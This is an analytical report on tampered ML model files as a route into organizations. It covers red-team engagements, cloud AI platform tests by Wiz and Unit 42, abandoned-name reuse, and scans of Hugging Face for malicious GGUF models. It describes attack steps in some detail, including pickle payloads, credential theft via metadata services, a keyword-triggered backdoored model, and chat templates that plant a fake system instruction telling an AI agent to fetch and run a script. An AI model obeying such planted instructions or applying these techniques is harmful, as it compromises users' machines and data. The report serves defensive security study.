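Some organizations separate their ML environment from their other systems. This can work: in the federal agency test, separation kept CISA's team out of the Windows network until the team found another way in. But the Solaris machines the team already controlled contained personal information and other sensitive data, which the team obtained. Similarly, a boundary around an ML environment protects the rest of the company but not the training data inside it with the malicious code.

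Data from cloud customers suggest that ML environments are often poorly isolated, though few have full control of the cloud account. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) draws on data from more than 1,200 organizations that use the company's product. Among those with SageMaker, 70.8% had no custom private network for it and 74.6% had notebooks with direct internet access. About 76% allowed root access, which gives full control of the notebook machine but not necessarily of the company's storage. Only 6.3% had notebooks with administrator rights over the cloud account.

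Orca also states that 80% of users leave all five of SageMaker's insecure default settings on. This doesn't fit its finding that only 47.9% leave one particular setting of the five unchanged, so the figures for individual settings are safer to use.

Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organizations have roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services can use. This figure probably understates how many organizations have sensitive data within reach of those services, because a role that can read every customer record isn't excessive if the training job needs those records. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organizations with notebooks on Google's Vertex AI had at least one running under a default account with too many permissions.

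When many customers share a platform, separation must also protect them from each other. Researchers at the security company Wiz tested whether it did.

### Models that nobody loads

The most serious weakness in the argument is q, because someone who publishes a tampered model may find that no one ever loads it. Orca found Hugging Face's download package at 60.8% of organizations that had adopted AI, but this is not an estimate of q, since having the package doesn't show that anyone used it to fetch a model. Transformers had exactly the same share, probably because installing it also installs the download package. Even regular users load only a tiny fraction of what is on the hub.

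An intruder can go after a particular target without waiting for a chance download. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) also considers direct delivery, in which the attacker sends the model by email or through cloud storage. Wood's approach is to tamper with a model the target already uses, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to try a new one.

Both methods can raise q, but they take extra work. Direct delivery is a form of phishing, and tampering with a model already in use requires write access to wherever the target gets it. Even then, someone has to load the model in the ML environment rather than on an isolated machine, and the format and settings have to let its code run. The model route looked short partly because the example counted several steps as one. If q consists of three such requirements, each with a 0.6 chance of being met, q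 is about 0.22 and the advantage over the office route disappears.

### The facts that decide the matter

An organization's exposure to a malicious model depends most on which machine first loads the downloaded file, and with whose permissions. Malicious code has little to take from a machine with no credentials, sensitive data or outside connection. If the model is loaded in a notebook with a data scientist's full access, the code may need few further steps to reach sensitive data. The risk then depends on what the notebook can read without another login and whether it can send data to an arbitrary server.

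The value of q depends on how staff choose models. A team that tries any popular model from a public hub is more exposed than one that loads a few approved models at fixed versions, especially if its software still accepts pickle files or custom model code.

How close a loaded model is to sensitive data also depends on where the organization keeps that data. A manufacturer might train its models on photographs of machine parts but keep its most valuable secrets in a separate design system, far from the ML environment. And if one stolen office password opens the whole network, an intruder has little reason to attack through a model.

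## Reports from authorized red-team engagements

In 2023, Adrian Wood impersonated companies on Hugging Face to test whether someone at a target would load a tampered model. File formats and network diagrams can't show how likely that is. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (March 2024), Wood reported using the method in red-team work and in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who find and report weaknesses. Wood was on Dropbox's red team, and told ITSPmagazine that Dropbox was one of the company names Wood had registered. Bug bounties are usually looser than red-team engagements, because the outsider works from published rules, often without anyone at the company knowing about a particular attempt.

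### Accounts in companies' names

An organization on Hugging Face is a shared account through which several people publish and edit models. Any user could create one under any unclaimed name, whatever their email address. Wood registered such accounts in the names of real companies. The accounts lacked the "Verified" badge, but in Wood's experience this did not change how people behaved.

Wood had planned to use the names to make tampered models look more credible. Instead, employees of the companies found the accounts and asked to join. Wood let them in and allowed them to add models, and some set up public or private repositories. As the account owner, Wood could read and change whatever they uploaded. Wood could also invite staff by email, and the invitations looked official because Hugging Face sent them.

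### What MITRE lists as done

MITRE ATLAS includes the exercise as case study AML.CS0027, under Wood's online name, threlfall_hax. The case study has 16 steps. MITRE describes some as things Wood did, others as things Wood could have done, and a few as general consequences, such as what happens when "any future user" loads the model.

| Step | Content | Status in the case study |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Wood registers an account in a company's name; employees join and upload private models | Done |
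| 4 | Theft of those models | Possible |
| 5–6 | Wood adds a remote-control program to a model and uploads the altered version | Done |
| 7–8 | Users receive the altered model, and the program starts when they load it | General consequence |
| 9 | Wood disguises the program | Done |
| 10 | The program gives Wood control from outside | General consequence |
| 11 | Wood looks for access keys in the machine's settings and in notebooks | Done |
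| 12–13 | Theft of the keys; a search for other models | Possible |
| 14–15 | Wood obtains a model-editing tool and uses it to put false facts into a Llama 2 model | Done, as a demonstration |
| 16 | Financial or reputational harm from false answers | Possible |

Wood could search a machine for keys only if the program was running there, so step 11 implies that somebody loaded the model. MITRE doesn't say which company it was, what kind of machine Wood searched, or whether the search found any keys. The case study therefore supports the claim that a tampered model can provide a foothold, but it doesn't record Wood taking any high-value data.

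MITRE says Wood altered a model and put it back, but Dark Reading says only that Wood could have tampered with the models that employees uploaded. In the ITSPmagazine interview, Wood went further than MITRE and described using write access to a company's model registry to change a language model's answer about the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney. MITRE lists only a demonstration of this kind of editing and says Wood "could have" searched the victim's environment for models. Wood may have been describing a different test, or one that the case study covers only in part. The interview is first-hand evidence that an intruder can get from a loaded model to the registry, but nobody from the affected company confirms it in these accounts.

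In *A cactus coup at the goldrush saloon*, the summary of a February 2024 conference talk, Wood and Walker (2024) claimed to have compromised "some of the largest companies in the world". They said Wood had discovered one of the techniques entirely by accident. This was probably impersonating organizations, since Wood had not expected employees to ask to join. The summary was written to attract an audience and does not name the companies or give their number, so it adds little to the evidence from the case study.

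### The alert that looked like training

One of Wood's early versions set off an alert at a target. The investigator thought the activity was probably a training job and advised the security team to check with the person running it. According to Wood, nobody took the matter further.

The organization's monitoring raised an alert, but the investigator misinterpreted it. The program was a well-known remote-control tool, and Wood believes an ordinary malware-scanning service would have recognized it. If so, the investigator could have found the intrusion with a quick scan of the file, without knowing anything about machine learning.

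The case shows how an innocent explanation that is usually correct can end an investigation early. One alert isn't enough to conclude that ML environments are especially hard to monitor, however. At the government-services body that CISA tested, alerts about an ordinary phishing attack also led to no effective response. Wood hasn't published how many other attempts caused alerts, or how many a security product blocked.

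### The Dropbox talk and Wood's review

Wood and Mary Walker, who worked on threat intelligence at Dropbox, presented the method at the Black Hat Asia conference on April 18, 2024. Their talk covered models built with Keras that ran hidden code while still making correct predictions, so a user who tested such a model would find nothing wrong with it. Wood told ITSPmagazine that anyone who could operate a remote-control system could carry out the attack, and that most hackers could operate one.

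Walker's part was about defense. Walker had investigated malware but had no background in machine learning before the project. OffSecML, a wiki of attacks and defenses for machine learning, links the talk to bhakti, an open-source tool by Walker that looks for layers that can run code in certain types of model and can also monitor Hugging Face for new models. Walker also pointed out that companies have legitimate reasons to adjust a model's answers, so defenders may see from a log that somebody changed a model but not whether the change was malicious.

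A month before the talk, Wood reviewed what had made the attacks work and concluded that making a malicious model was "just the first step", and that even a cleverly built file is harmless if nobody runs it. Impersonating organizations was the most effective way Wood had found to bring a model to people's attention. Wood also mentioned that some of the test files from this work had turned up in other people's articles about malicious models. Wood thought that many of the malicious files on Hugging Face at the time came from bounty hunters and red teams, and expected real criminals to take over existing accounts and replace their models instead.

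Wood's conclusion is plausible, because the impersonation didn't depend on a particular file format. The model in MITRE's case study used a Keras Lambda layer, which Keras now blocks by default in its current format, but someone running a fake company account could still deceive employees in the same way and use another kind of file. But Wood tried several methods at about the same time and hasn't published results for each one, so the ranking is an experienced tester's judgment rather than a measurement.

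### What Hugging Face has changed

Wood's review asked Hugging Face for several changes:

- stricter checks on who can create an organization, such as requiring an email address at the company's own domain
- invitations that come visibly from the person who sent them
- detection of one person running several organizations
- checks for names that closely resemble popular ones
- mandatory two-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at login, for popular repositories

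Hugging Face has introduced or documented some related protections, but they only partly match the list. As of April 2026, Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lets organizations on paid plans require two-factor authentication for all their members. An organization with a verified domain can also require an administrator to approve new users whose email addresses match that domain. Both settings protect the owner of an organization's account from outsiders, so neither would have stopped Wood's exercise, in which an outsider owned the account.

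The badge addresses impersonation more directly, but users have to check for it themselves. In *Organization Verification*, a forum thread started by the user abdusahmbzuai, a Hugging Face employee explained that anyone can create an organization and choose its name, and that verification only adds a badge. The employee was answering a company that had found its name and logo on someone else's account. The company could open a new account and have it verified, have Hugging Face ask the holder to transfer the old one, or contact Hugging Face's legal department. The thread is undated, but in December 2024 Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* still described creating an organization as filling in a form and mentioned no identity check.

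Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reports several repositories that impersonated well-known organizations, so Wood was not the only person doing this. The security company also notes that people easily overlook a missing badge, and that a program downloading a model gets no indication of whether the publisher is verified. The badge therefore helps an automated pipeline only if somebody has checked the publisher beforehand. The security research group Unit 42 also found that anyone can register the name of a deleted account, so a name can pass to a new owner.

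Two newer features are more relevant to the account takeovers that Wood predicted. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), since June 8 publishers have been able to release models from an automated build system without storing a Hugging Face access key there. Since June 12, enterprise customers have been able to create separate accounts for automated jobs, with keys limited to what each job needs. An intruder who breaks into a build system should therefore find fewer keys that let them replace a model. The June entries include no change to who may register a company's name.

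### IBM's tests of training platforms

X-Force Red, IBM's testing team, has published two studies of attacks on the platforms where companies build models. The first, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January 2025), covers Microsoft's Azure ML, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. In all three cases the intruder already has valid credentials, for example from phishing a data scientist or from a key left in public code. The study describes how the intruder could then copy private datasets from BigML and trained models from Azure ML and Vertex AI. It mentions code hidden in models only briefly and refers readers to Wood and Walker for that.

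The second study, by Hawkins alone, came out in mid-2025. It covers Azure ML again and adds Amazon SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source system for tracking training runs and storing models. Hawkins writes that X-Force Red has carried out all seven of the study's scenarios in client engagements.

| Scenario | Access the intruder starts with | What the intruder reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notebook to MLflow | A data scientist's Azure ML credentials, after phishing and taking over accounts on the office network | The MLflow server, with a password from the notebook |
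| 2. MLflow registry | The same password | Trained models |
| 3. Source code to SageMaker | Phishing, then a source-code access key from a shared folder | A training machine and its credentials, sometimes with training data |
| 4. SageMaker notebook settings | Amazon keys from public code, with full control of SageMaker | Root access to a notebook machine |
| 5. SageMaker registry | Amazon keys from public code, with read-only access | Trained models |
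| 6. Tampered SageMaker model | Amazon keys that can change stored files | The machine that runs the model |
| 7. Tampered Azure ML model | A data scientist's access token, from phishing | The machine that runs the model, with possible access to data that users send it |

Only the last two scenarios use a tampered model, and in both the intruder is already inside. The intruder downloads one of the company's own models, adds code to a pickle file and puts it back. The code runs when the company deploys the model. The intruder is using the model file to move laterally, so no employee has to choose a model from a public hub.

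In scenario 6, the intruder can change files in Amazon's storage service but has only read access to SageMaker itself. If the company's model servers load pickle files from that storage, the intruder can still run code on them, even though an administrator might reasonably assume otherwise. A company that reviews access to its ML platform therefore also has to review who can write to the storage behind it.

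Hawkins advises testers to try this outside production systems to avoid disrupting the client's business. Such a test can show whether the platform accepts and runs the altered file and whether anyone notices the change. It reveals less about what an intruder could reach from the real server, because the test copy may have different permissions.

Praetorian, another security company, also draws on a red-team engagement in an article about these platforms. Praetorian warns that companies worry about chatbots leaking secrets, while the systems that train and run models are often designed to favor ease of use over isolation. This warning is consistent with IBM's results, but it concerns the platforms in general rather than model files as a way in.

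### Earlier support in testers' tools

Other testers had thought of model files before Wood. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) reports that Mythic, a remote-control platform for red teams, added a module in August 2022 that could put its program inside a pickle model. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, inferred that some penetration testers already treated models as a route of attack.

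The inference is reasonable but goes a little beyond the evidence. A new module shows that a developer thought testers would want it, not that anyone had used it against a client. The module's date is more informative, because it means the technical part of Wood's method had been available in a common tool for a year when Wood published the method in August 2023. This is another reason to think Wood's main contribution was a way of getting people to load the file. HiddenLayer adds that some criminal groups also use Mythic, so the module was not available only to authorized testers.

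### The missing number of attempts

Wood described the approach as trying everything at once against a wide variety of targets, but never published how many there were, so nobody can calculate a success rate. If tampered models ran at three companies, the published accounts are compatible with Wood having tried ten or a hundred. With ten, the chance of someone loading the model and its code running would be about 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.22 in the earlier example of an office with five steps to the data. With a hundred, the chance would be 0.03, and phishing would have been a much better choice.

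CISA reports that two of the seven tailored emails in its 2022 test worked. Most of the attempts failed, but seven emails are too few for a general estimate. Neither Wood nor IBM gives comparable figures. IBM doesn't state how many clients it tested or how often a scenario failed, and it may have left out clients whose controls stopped the testers because they would make a less interesting article.

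The accounts also don't compare model files with other ways into an organization. For a fair comparison, testers would have to try both a tampered model and a phishing campaign against the same organizations, with similar time and effort. IBM's testers knew about Wood and Walker's work, but their scenarios begin with phishing and stray credentials. Hawkins set out to study what an intruder can do after getting credentials, so these starting points don't show that those routes were easier.

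Bug bounties may make the method look more successful than it would be in an ordinary engagement. A bounty hunter can try many companies and continue with whichever responds, while a tester with one client has to get into that one. Someone commissioning a test needs to know the chance of success against a particular organization. Wood's exercise shows that this chance was above zero for at least one real company in 2023, when few defenders were looking for the method.

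## Researchers' tests of shared AI platforms

A shared AI platform runs models on its own computers for many customers, called *tenants*, who may upload models that contain code. The platform has to keep each tenant away from the others' models, data and passwords. Researchers can test this separation with an ordinary account and a model they have built.

In most of these tests, the platform loads whatever its customers upload, so researchers don't have to trick anyone into loading a file, and q in the earlier example is 1. The tests are therefore good evidence of how far code in a model can get once it runs, but they don't measure how often a company's staff would load a stranger's file. The work on reused model names is a partial exception.

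### Wiz's test of Hugging Face

Besides its model hub, Hugging Face has a service called the Inference API, which lets people try a model without installing anything. In 2024, any user could upload a model and run it there, and researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, started with only that permission. They copied GPT-2, an old and widely used language model, and altered the copy so that its pickle file would open a remote-control connection while loading. They uploaded it as a private model and sent it a request. The service loaded the file, which gave the researchers control of the container it ran in. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files and labeled the ones it considered dangerous, but still ran them.

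For convenience, the team also made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command if the question contained a secret keyword. Someone who checked only the model's answers would have noticed nothing wrong, as with the Keras models that Wood and Walker presented.

The container belonged to an Amazon-hosted Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers under central management. A few default settings let the researchers pose as one of these machines. Amazon's machines can look up their own settings and temporary credentials at an internal address called the metadata service. By default, containers running on them could query it too, so the researchers obtained the host machine's credentials. They could exchange these for a token that the cluster would accept, but only if they knew the cluster's name. After a few wrong guesses, they noticed that the credentials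 also let them list machines, another default, and they found the name in a label on the machines.

With the token, the team could list all the containers in the cluster and read stored secrets, meaning passwords and keys. In its introduction, Wiz says the team compromised "the entire service" and could have reached other customers' models. The detailed account goes no further than reading the secrets. Given what such secrets usually unlock, the team probably could have opened another customer's model, but Wiz did not demonstrate this.

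Wiz recommended configuring the metadata service more strictly so that containers cannot reach it. With that change, the researchers could still have run code in their own container, but they could not have used the metadata service to get out of it.

### The shared container registry

Wiz's other finding at Hugging Face concerned Spaces, a service that hosts customers' AI applications. A customer supplies instructions for building a container, and Hugging Face builds and runs it. The researchers first ran code in a finished application and found it well isolated, so they ran code during the build step instead. The build machine could connect to an internal container registry that also served other customers, and the researchers had permission to download and overwrite every image in it.

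An intruder could have used this to replace other customers' applications with altered ones. Wiz doesn't report overwriting anyone's image, and in a shorter summary it calls the attack on customers theoretical. The researchers didn't need a tampered model, since Spaces runs customers' programs by design. The finding is serious for shared platforms, but it shouldn't count as evidence about model files.

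### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face confirmed that the researchers had used pickle to run code on its systems, and said it had resolved all the issues. It also tightened the separation between the areas where models run and the rest of its systems. By then Hugging Face was using Wiz's products to look for vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, and the two companies coordinated their announcements, so neither company's account of the repair is independent.

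Hugging Face considered banning pickle, doing nothing, or keeping it while reducing the risk. It chose the last option, with scanning, warnings and safetensors as an alternative, saying that many people still used pickle for low-risk work. It also warned that pickle "may be unsupported in the near future", but the format was still common on the site a year later. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a real incident, separate from these tests.

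### ModeLeak: from one model to the others in a project

A company that rents its own space on a cloud platform may worry less about other customers than about its own models endangering each other. In *ModeLeak*, from late 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this risk on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Unit 42 worked in its own test project (Google groups a customer's resources into projects).

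The researchers needed permission to import and deploy a model. They trained a harmless model, exported it, and edited one of its files to specify a different container image. When they imported and deployed the altered model, their code ran. They had not changed the weights, so a rule allowing only safetensors would not have stopped them.

The code ran with read-only permissions under a service account, an identity meant for programs. The team tried to create, change and delete resources and failed each time, but they could list the other deployments in the project, download their container images and copy the trained models from storage. They also copied adapters, the sets of additional weights that fine-tuning produces for a large language model, even though Google's interface had disabled the export button for those models.

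Unit 42 calls the adapters highly sensitive because they contain the results of training on private data. That description is fair, but an adapter only modifies a base model, so a thief would also need the base model to run the complete system. The researchers didn't try to recover training records from the weights. For a company whose main asset is its tuned models, the attack reached high-value data in a few steps. A hospital would probably care more about the patient records used in training, which the researchers did not reach through the deployed model.

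*ModeLeak* also describes a different flaw that did give access to data of that kind. Someone with permission to create training jobs could run code under a Google-managed identity that could read and change all of the project's storage and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The researchers used a custom container for this and needed no model, so the worst exposure in the study was an ordinary permissions problem.

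Unit 42 describes a data scientist who imports a poisoned model from a public hub, but in the test its researchers imported the model themselves. They downloaded images from restricted internal Google repositories but copied models only from their own test project, so the results don't show access to another customer's models. Google fixed both flaws.

### Vertex AI in 2026

The repair seems to have been incomplete, or at least narrow. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026, describes a service account with the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*. The account could again read model files from other deployments in the same project, including a complete model with its weights.

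The new way in was through a predictable storage name. If a customer uploaded a model with Google's Python library and didn't choose a storage location, the library built a name from the project's identifier and region. An attacker could work out that name and, because storage names are unique across all of Google Cloud, claim it first by creating the location in their own account. The library checked whether the location existed but not who owned it, so it sent the customer's model to the attacker, who had about 2.5 seconds to replace it before Google's service read it. In the researchers' demonstration, an automated replacement took about 1.4 seconds. The customer would then deploy the substitute without any sign that something was wrong.

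The attacker didn't need access to the victim's project or have to deceive an employee. The attack worked only if the project had no default storage location in that region yet, and the attacker had to know the project's identifier, which is often public. From the deployed model, the researchers could also list the names of all the BigQuery datasets and tables in the victim's project. They don't report reading the tables' contents.

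Google added a random part to the name on March 31, 2026, and an ownership check in version 1.148.0 of the library on April 15. The flaw had no CVE number when it became public (The Hacker News, 2026), so an organization that looks only for CVEs could miss an old copy of the library in a notebook or build job. A similar flaw in another part of Vertex AI has a number, CVE-2026-2473. According to its GCVE (2026) record, there is no known exploitation and customers don't need to take any action.

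Unit 42's *Double Agents*, from March 2026, comes closest to demonstrating the full route from an uploaded file to high-value data. The team packaged an AI agent as a pickle file and deployed it on Vertex AI. The agent included a tool that revealed the credentials of the Google-managed identity it ran under. By default, that identity could read everything in the project's storage. The pickle file served only as packaging, and the agent's code ran because the platform is meant to run agents. The researchers treated tampering with someone else's pickle file as out of scope.

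The agent's credentials were broad enough in principle to cover Gmail and Google Drive, but by default it lacked the additional permissions needed to open them. Google also confirmed that the agent's identity couldn't alter the production images used by other customers. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to give each agent a service account with only the permissions it needs. Customers who keep the default may still be more exposed than they realize. Two months earlier, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), at another company, XM Cyber, reached a similar conclusion in *Double Agent*. They found that default settings in two parts of Vertex AI let users with few permissions take over more powerful Google-managed identities.

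### Model namespace reuse

In Unit 42's *ModeLeak* scenario, a data scientist has to choose the attacker's model and deploy it. An attacker who takes over an abandoned name can get a model deployed without persuading anyone to choose it. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), also of Unit 42, found that when an author deleted an account, anybody could register the name again and publish a different model at the old address.

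Whether users notice depends on how the original disappeared. If the author deletes the account, downloads fail, and someone will probably investigate. But a small company that has been bought by a larger one may move its models to the buyer's account and then delete its own. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so everyone's software keeps working. If a stranger later registers the old name and uploads a model, the redirect stops and the software fetches the stranger's model instead, with no interruption to make anyone suspicious.

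Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry had the same problem. Both let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalog, and in each catalog Saraf and Balassiano found several models whose author accounts no longer existed. Google had even marked some of its entries as verified, meaning it had checked that they could be deployed. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code to open a remote-control connection, which required only a Hugging Face account.

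On Vertex AI, the deployed model gave the researchers control of a dedicated container with little access to anything else. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. They describe this as an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. They report no lateral movement or data theft in either test. They removed the malicious code afterward but don't say whether any other customer had deployed one of the models before then.

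The researchers also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects, including several well-known ones, that referred to models under names anyone could claim. An ordinary company's software may already contain such a name, so this technique is more relevant to it than the tests of shared platforms are. The number of projects doesn't show how many organizations are at risk, because some of the references were in documentation, examples or default settings that users may never run. An intruder targeting a particular company would also have to find an abandoned name that the company uses.

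Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has checked its catalog daily for models with missing authors and blocked deployment of those models. The researchers describe no equivalent change at Microsoft and say the general risk remains. They advise users to fetch an exact revision of a model, because an impostor's new repository wouldn't contain it.

### The model's part and the platform's part

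The best evidence for separating the effect of the break-in from that of the provider comes from an experiment that tried the same break-in at three providers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe a flaw in NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that gives containers access to graphics processors. Anyone who controlled a container image could use the flaw to reach the host machine's files. The researchers tried it at Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate, which hosts AI models, starting each time with a normal customer workload.

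The results ranged from minor impact to a complete takeover of the service. According to Ben-Sasson and Riancho's (2025) Black Hat conference slides, the host at DigitalOcean held powerful credentials for a cluster of 727 machines, and customers' models, source code and secrets were within reach. At Replicate, the team used the host's files to get the password for a central queue of customers' requests, but its movements alerted the company's defenders. At Azure, the same exploit gave no access to other customers. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2. The researchers recommend a stronger barrier than containers alone, such as virtual machines.

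Wiz had already gained access to Replicate's queue in an earlier test, which it reported to the company in January 2024. The team had uploaded a malicious model packaged in Replicate's own container format. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that this container had no special privileges and no account on the cluster, but it shared a network connection with a neighboring container that was already logged in to the queue. The researchers inserted their own commands into that connection, which let them read a request and its result and change the answer. Replicate promptly added protections.

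Wiz's *SAPwned* reports a similar problem on a larger scale in SAP AI Core, the business software company's service for training and running models. The researchers began as a customer with basic permissions, and the service was designed to let customers run their own code. SAP restricted that code's network access, but it had failed to block a setting that let the code run as the program enforcing the restriction, which was exempt from it. Inside the network, the researchers found file stores that held customers' code and training data and required no password. They also found an unprotected management service that gave them administrator rights over the cluster.

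Wiz argues that protecting those internal services could have reduced the damage "from a complete service takeover to a minor security incident". Wiz got around SAP's February 2024 patch within two weeks, and SAP did not finish the repairs until May.

| Test | How the researchers' code started | What let it go further | What came within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Inference API | Pickle file in an uploaded model | Containers could obtain the host's identity | Secrets, and probably other customers' models |
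| Hugging Face, Spaces | Build step of an application | Registry shared between customers | Other customers' container images |
| ModeLeak, deployed model | Altered container setting in a model | Read access across the project | Other models and adapters in the project |
| Namespace reuse, Vertex AI | Model under an abandoned name | Nothing | The model's own container |
| Namespace reuse, Azure | Model under an abandoned name | The endpoint's permissions | A first foothold in the user's Azure environment |
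| Replicate, first test | Model in a container | Shared connection to a central queue | Customers' prompts and results |
| SAP AI Core | Training job, as SAP intended | Unprotected internal services | Customers' files and cloud credentials |

In each row, the researchers' file gave them their first code execution and little else. How far they got afterward depended on permissions, network boundaries and stored credentials, as it does after any break-in. A platform that sells the ability to run customers' code can't prevent that first execution, so its security depends almost entirely on isolation. A company that only wants to use a downloaded model can isolate it and also refuse formats and settings that let a file run code.

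### Choice of targets and stopping points

Wiz and Unit 42 chose platforms where they expected to find vulnerabilities. Wiz specializes in isolation flaws and had a checklist of common mistakes in Amazon's Kubernetes service before it looked at Hugging Face. Neither company says how many platforms it tested without success, so nobody can use these cases to estimate what share of providers is vulnerable. The Azure result is useful partly because it is a rare published case in which a platform's defenses largely worked. Both companies sell products that protect against the risks they describe.

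The researchers generally stopped once they had shown that access was possible. At Replicate, they planned to prove this using a request from a second account of their own. At SAP, they retrieved the cloud credentials stored for their own account and inferred that they could have done the same for others. Wiz says no SAP customer data was compromised. A real thief would have had to copy a large amount of data without being caught, and the tests provide little evidence of how likely that was. The second Replicate test is the only one in which the researchers report that their activity alerted defenders.

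## Scans of public model hubs

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes through a project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or about 1.5 per million repositories. All five were in GGUF format. Only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF models, so the rate among those was about 22 per million. The five models' download counters had reached 2,428 by the next day.

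Red teams and platform researchers build their own malicious models, so their tests can't show how many other people publish them. A scan can give some idea, but the result depends heavily on what the scan reads and when it runs.

### The two campaigns

Two of the five models came from an account called Mir2k. They were "uncensored" versions of existing language models, meaning somebody had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests. Each file had a remote-control program for Windows hidden at the end, in the part that loading software ignores. Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with ordinary chat templates, so anyone who checked the templates then would have found nothing wrong. On November 26, Mir2k replaced them with templates that made the model begin every reply with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

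*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the program collects saved browser passwords, looks for two brands of cryptocurrency wallet, and can record keystrokes and the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k may have been preparing to publish malicious versions as soon as those models came out, according to *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (Local Model Watch, 2026).

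The other account, timdedid, published three copies of one small model. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown. The five repositories held three different models from two accounts, and a researcher could reasonably report any of those numbers.

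Both campaigns seem to have targeted people who run models on their own computers. A Windows program would not run on the Linux servers where most training happens, and cryptocurrency wallets are rare in a company's ML environment. A data scientist's Windows laptop is a more plausible business target, since its browser may have saved passwords for work accounts.

### What the scan read

The scan covered every public repository but didn't look for every kind of malicious content. Local Model Watch reports that Düzgün analyzed 572,184 chat templates without running them and read only the headers and ends of the GGUF files, because the models totaled 2.56 petabytes. Düzgün then reviewed the results by hand and removed security tests and research samples.

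These checks suit the methods that Mir2k and timdedid used. They would not find a pickle file that runs code while loading, or harmful Python code shipped with a model. The GGUF figure is therefore more reliable than the figure of 1.5 per million, which includes about three million repositories counted as clean even though the checks were mostly for a format those repositories don't contain.

The omission of pickle matters a lot. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used it, and they cite a study that found that the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. Monthly downloads of popular repositories containing pickle were still growing, and PyTorch's restriction on what a pickle may call doesn't protect everyone who uses these repositories. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 15.4% had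 a model that wouldn't load with the restriction on. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

That same week, on November 24, the software supply chain security company JFrog also discovered an account publishing fake models that used custom model code to steal credentials. One of them also contained malicious pickle files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) puts the total at 13 repositories. Only two held malicious models. Nine held malformed files for testing how a loading program would react, and the other two appear from their names to have been for storing stolen data. Hugging Face disabled all 13 the day they were discovered, so a scan on November 26 would have missed them even if it covered pickle and custom code.

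A scan of Hugging Face also leaves out other hubs. Cornelißen found a copy of timdedid's model on Ollama, another site for sharing language models, with the same digital fingerprint as the malicious file. The copy had 173 downloads and was still available on November 29.

### How the date affects the count

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five models were uploaded between November 21 and 24 and that Hugging Face had disabled them by November 28. A scan before November 21 or after November 28 would have found none of them.

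A single scan can't show how often attackers upload malicious models, because the number online on a given day is roughly the number uploaded each day multiplied by the number of days each one stays up. If attackers uploaded five a week and Hugging Face removed each one after a week, any one scan would find about five, although the yearly total would be about 260. If November's five were the only ones uploaded all year, a scan that week would also find five.

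In January 2026, Hodgkinson ran an earlier scan for Splunk, a company that makes software for searching large volumes of machine data. It covered the templates of the 156,838 GGUF models then on Hugging Face. *Trust at Inference Time* reports that Hodgkinson narrowed these to about 50 distinct templates worth reading and found nothing malicious. The scan read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to check the template but not to find a program hidden at the end.

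Attackers may have discovered the method between January and November, but chance could also explain the difference between the scans. Düzgün found two attackers among 226,310 repositories. At that rate, a scan the size of Hodgkinson's would find 1.4 attackers on average and, if attackers act independently, none about a quarter of the time.

### Why counts range from zero to 51,700

| Count | What it covered | Result | Per million |
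|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | Templates of 156,838 GGUF models | 0 malicious | 0 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 malicious | 22 |
| JFrog, early 2024 | New uploads, mainly PyTorch and Keras | About 100 malicious, 10 of them "truly" so | Not known |
| JFrog, later count | Over a million models | 400 with malicious code | Under 400 |
| Protect AI, published May 2026 | Over four million models | 51,700 with unsafe or suspicious content | Under 13,000 |

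Much of the difference between counts comes from how people define "malicious". In early 2024 JFrog was checking new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports that JFrog found about 100 malicious models, excluding false positives and counting only those with "real, harmful payloads". But the same article attributes most "malicious" payloads to researchers and bounty hunters trying to get code to run. JFrog then told Ars Technica that 10 of the models were "truly malicious", according to the extract posted by l33tdawg (2024) as *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*.

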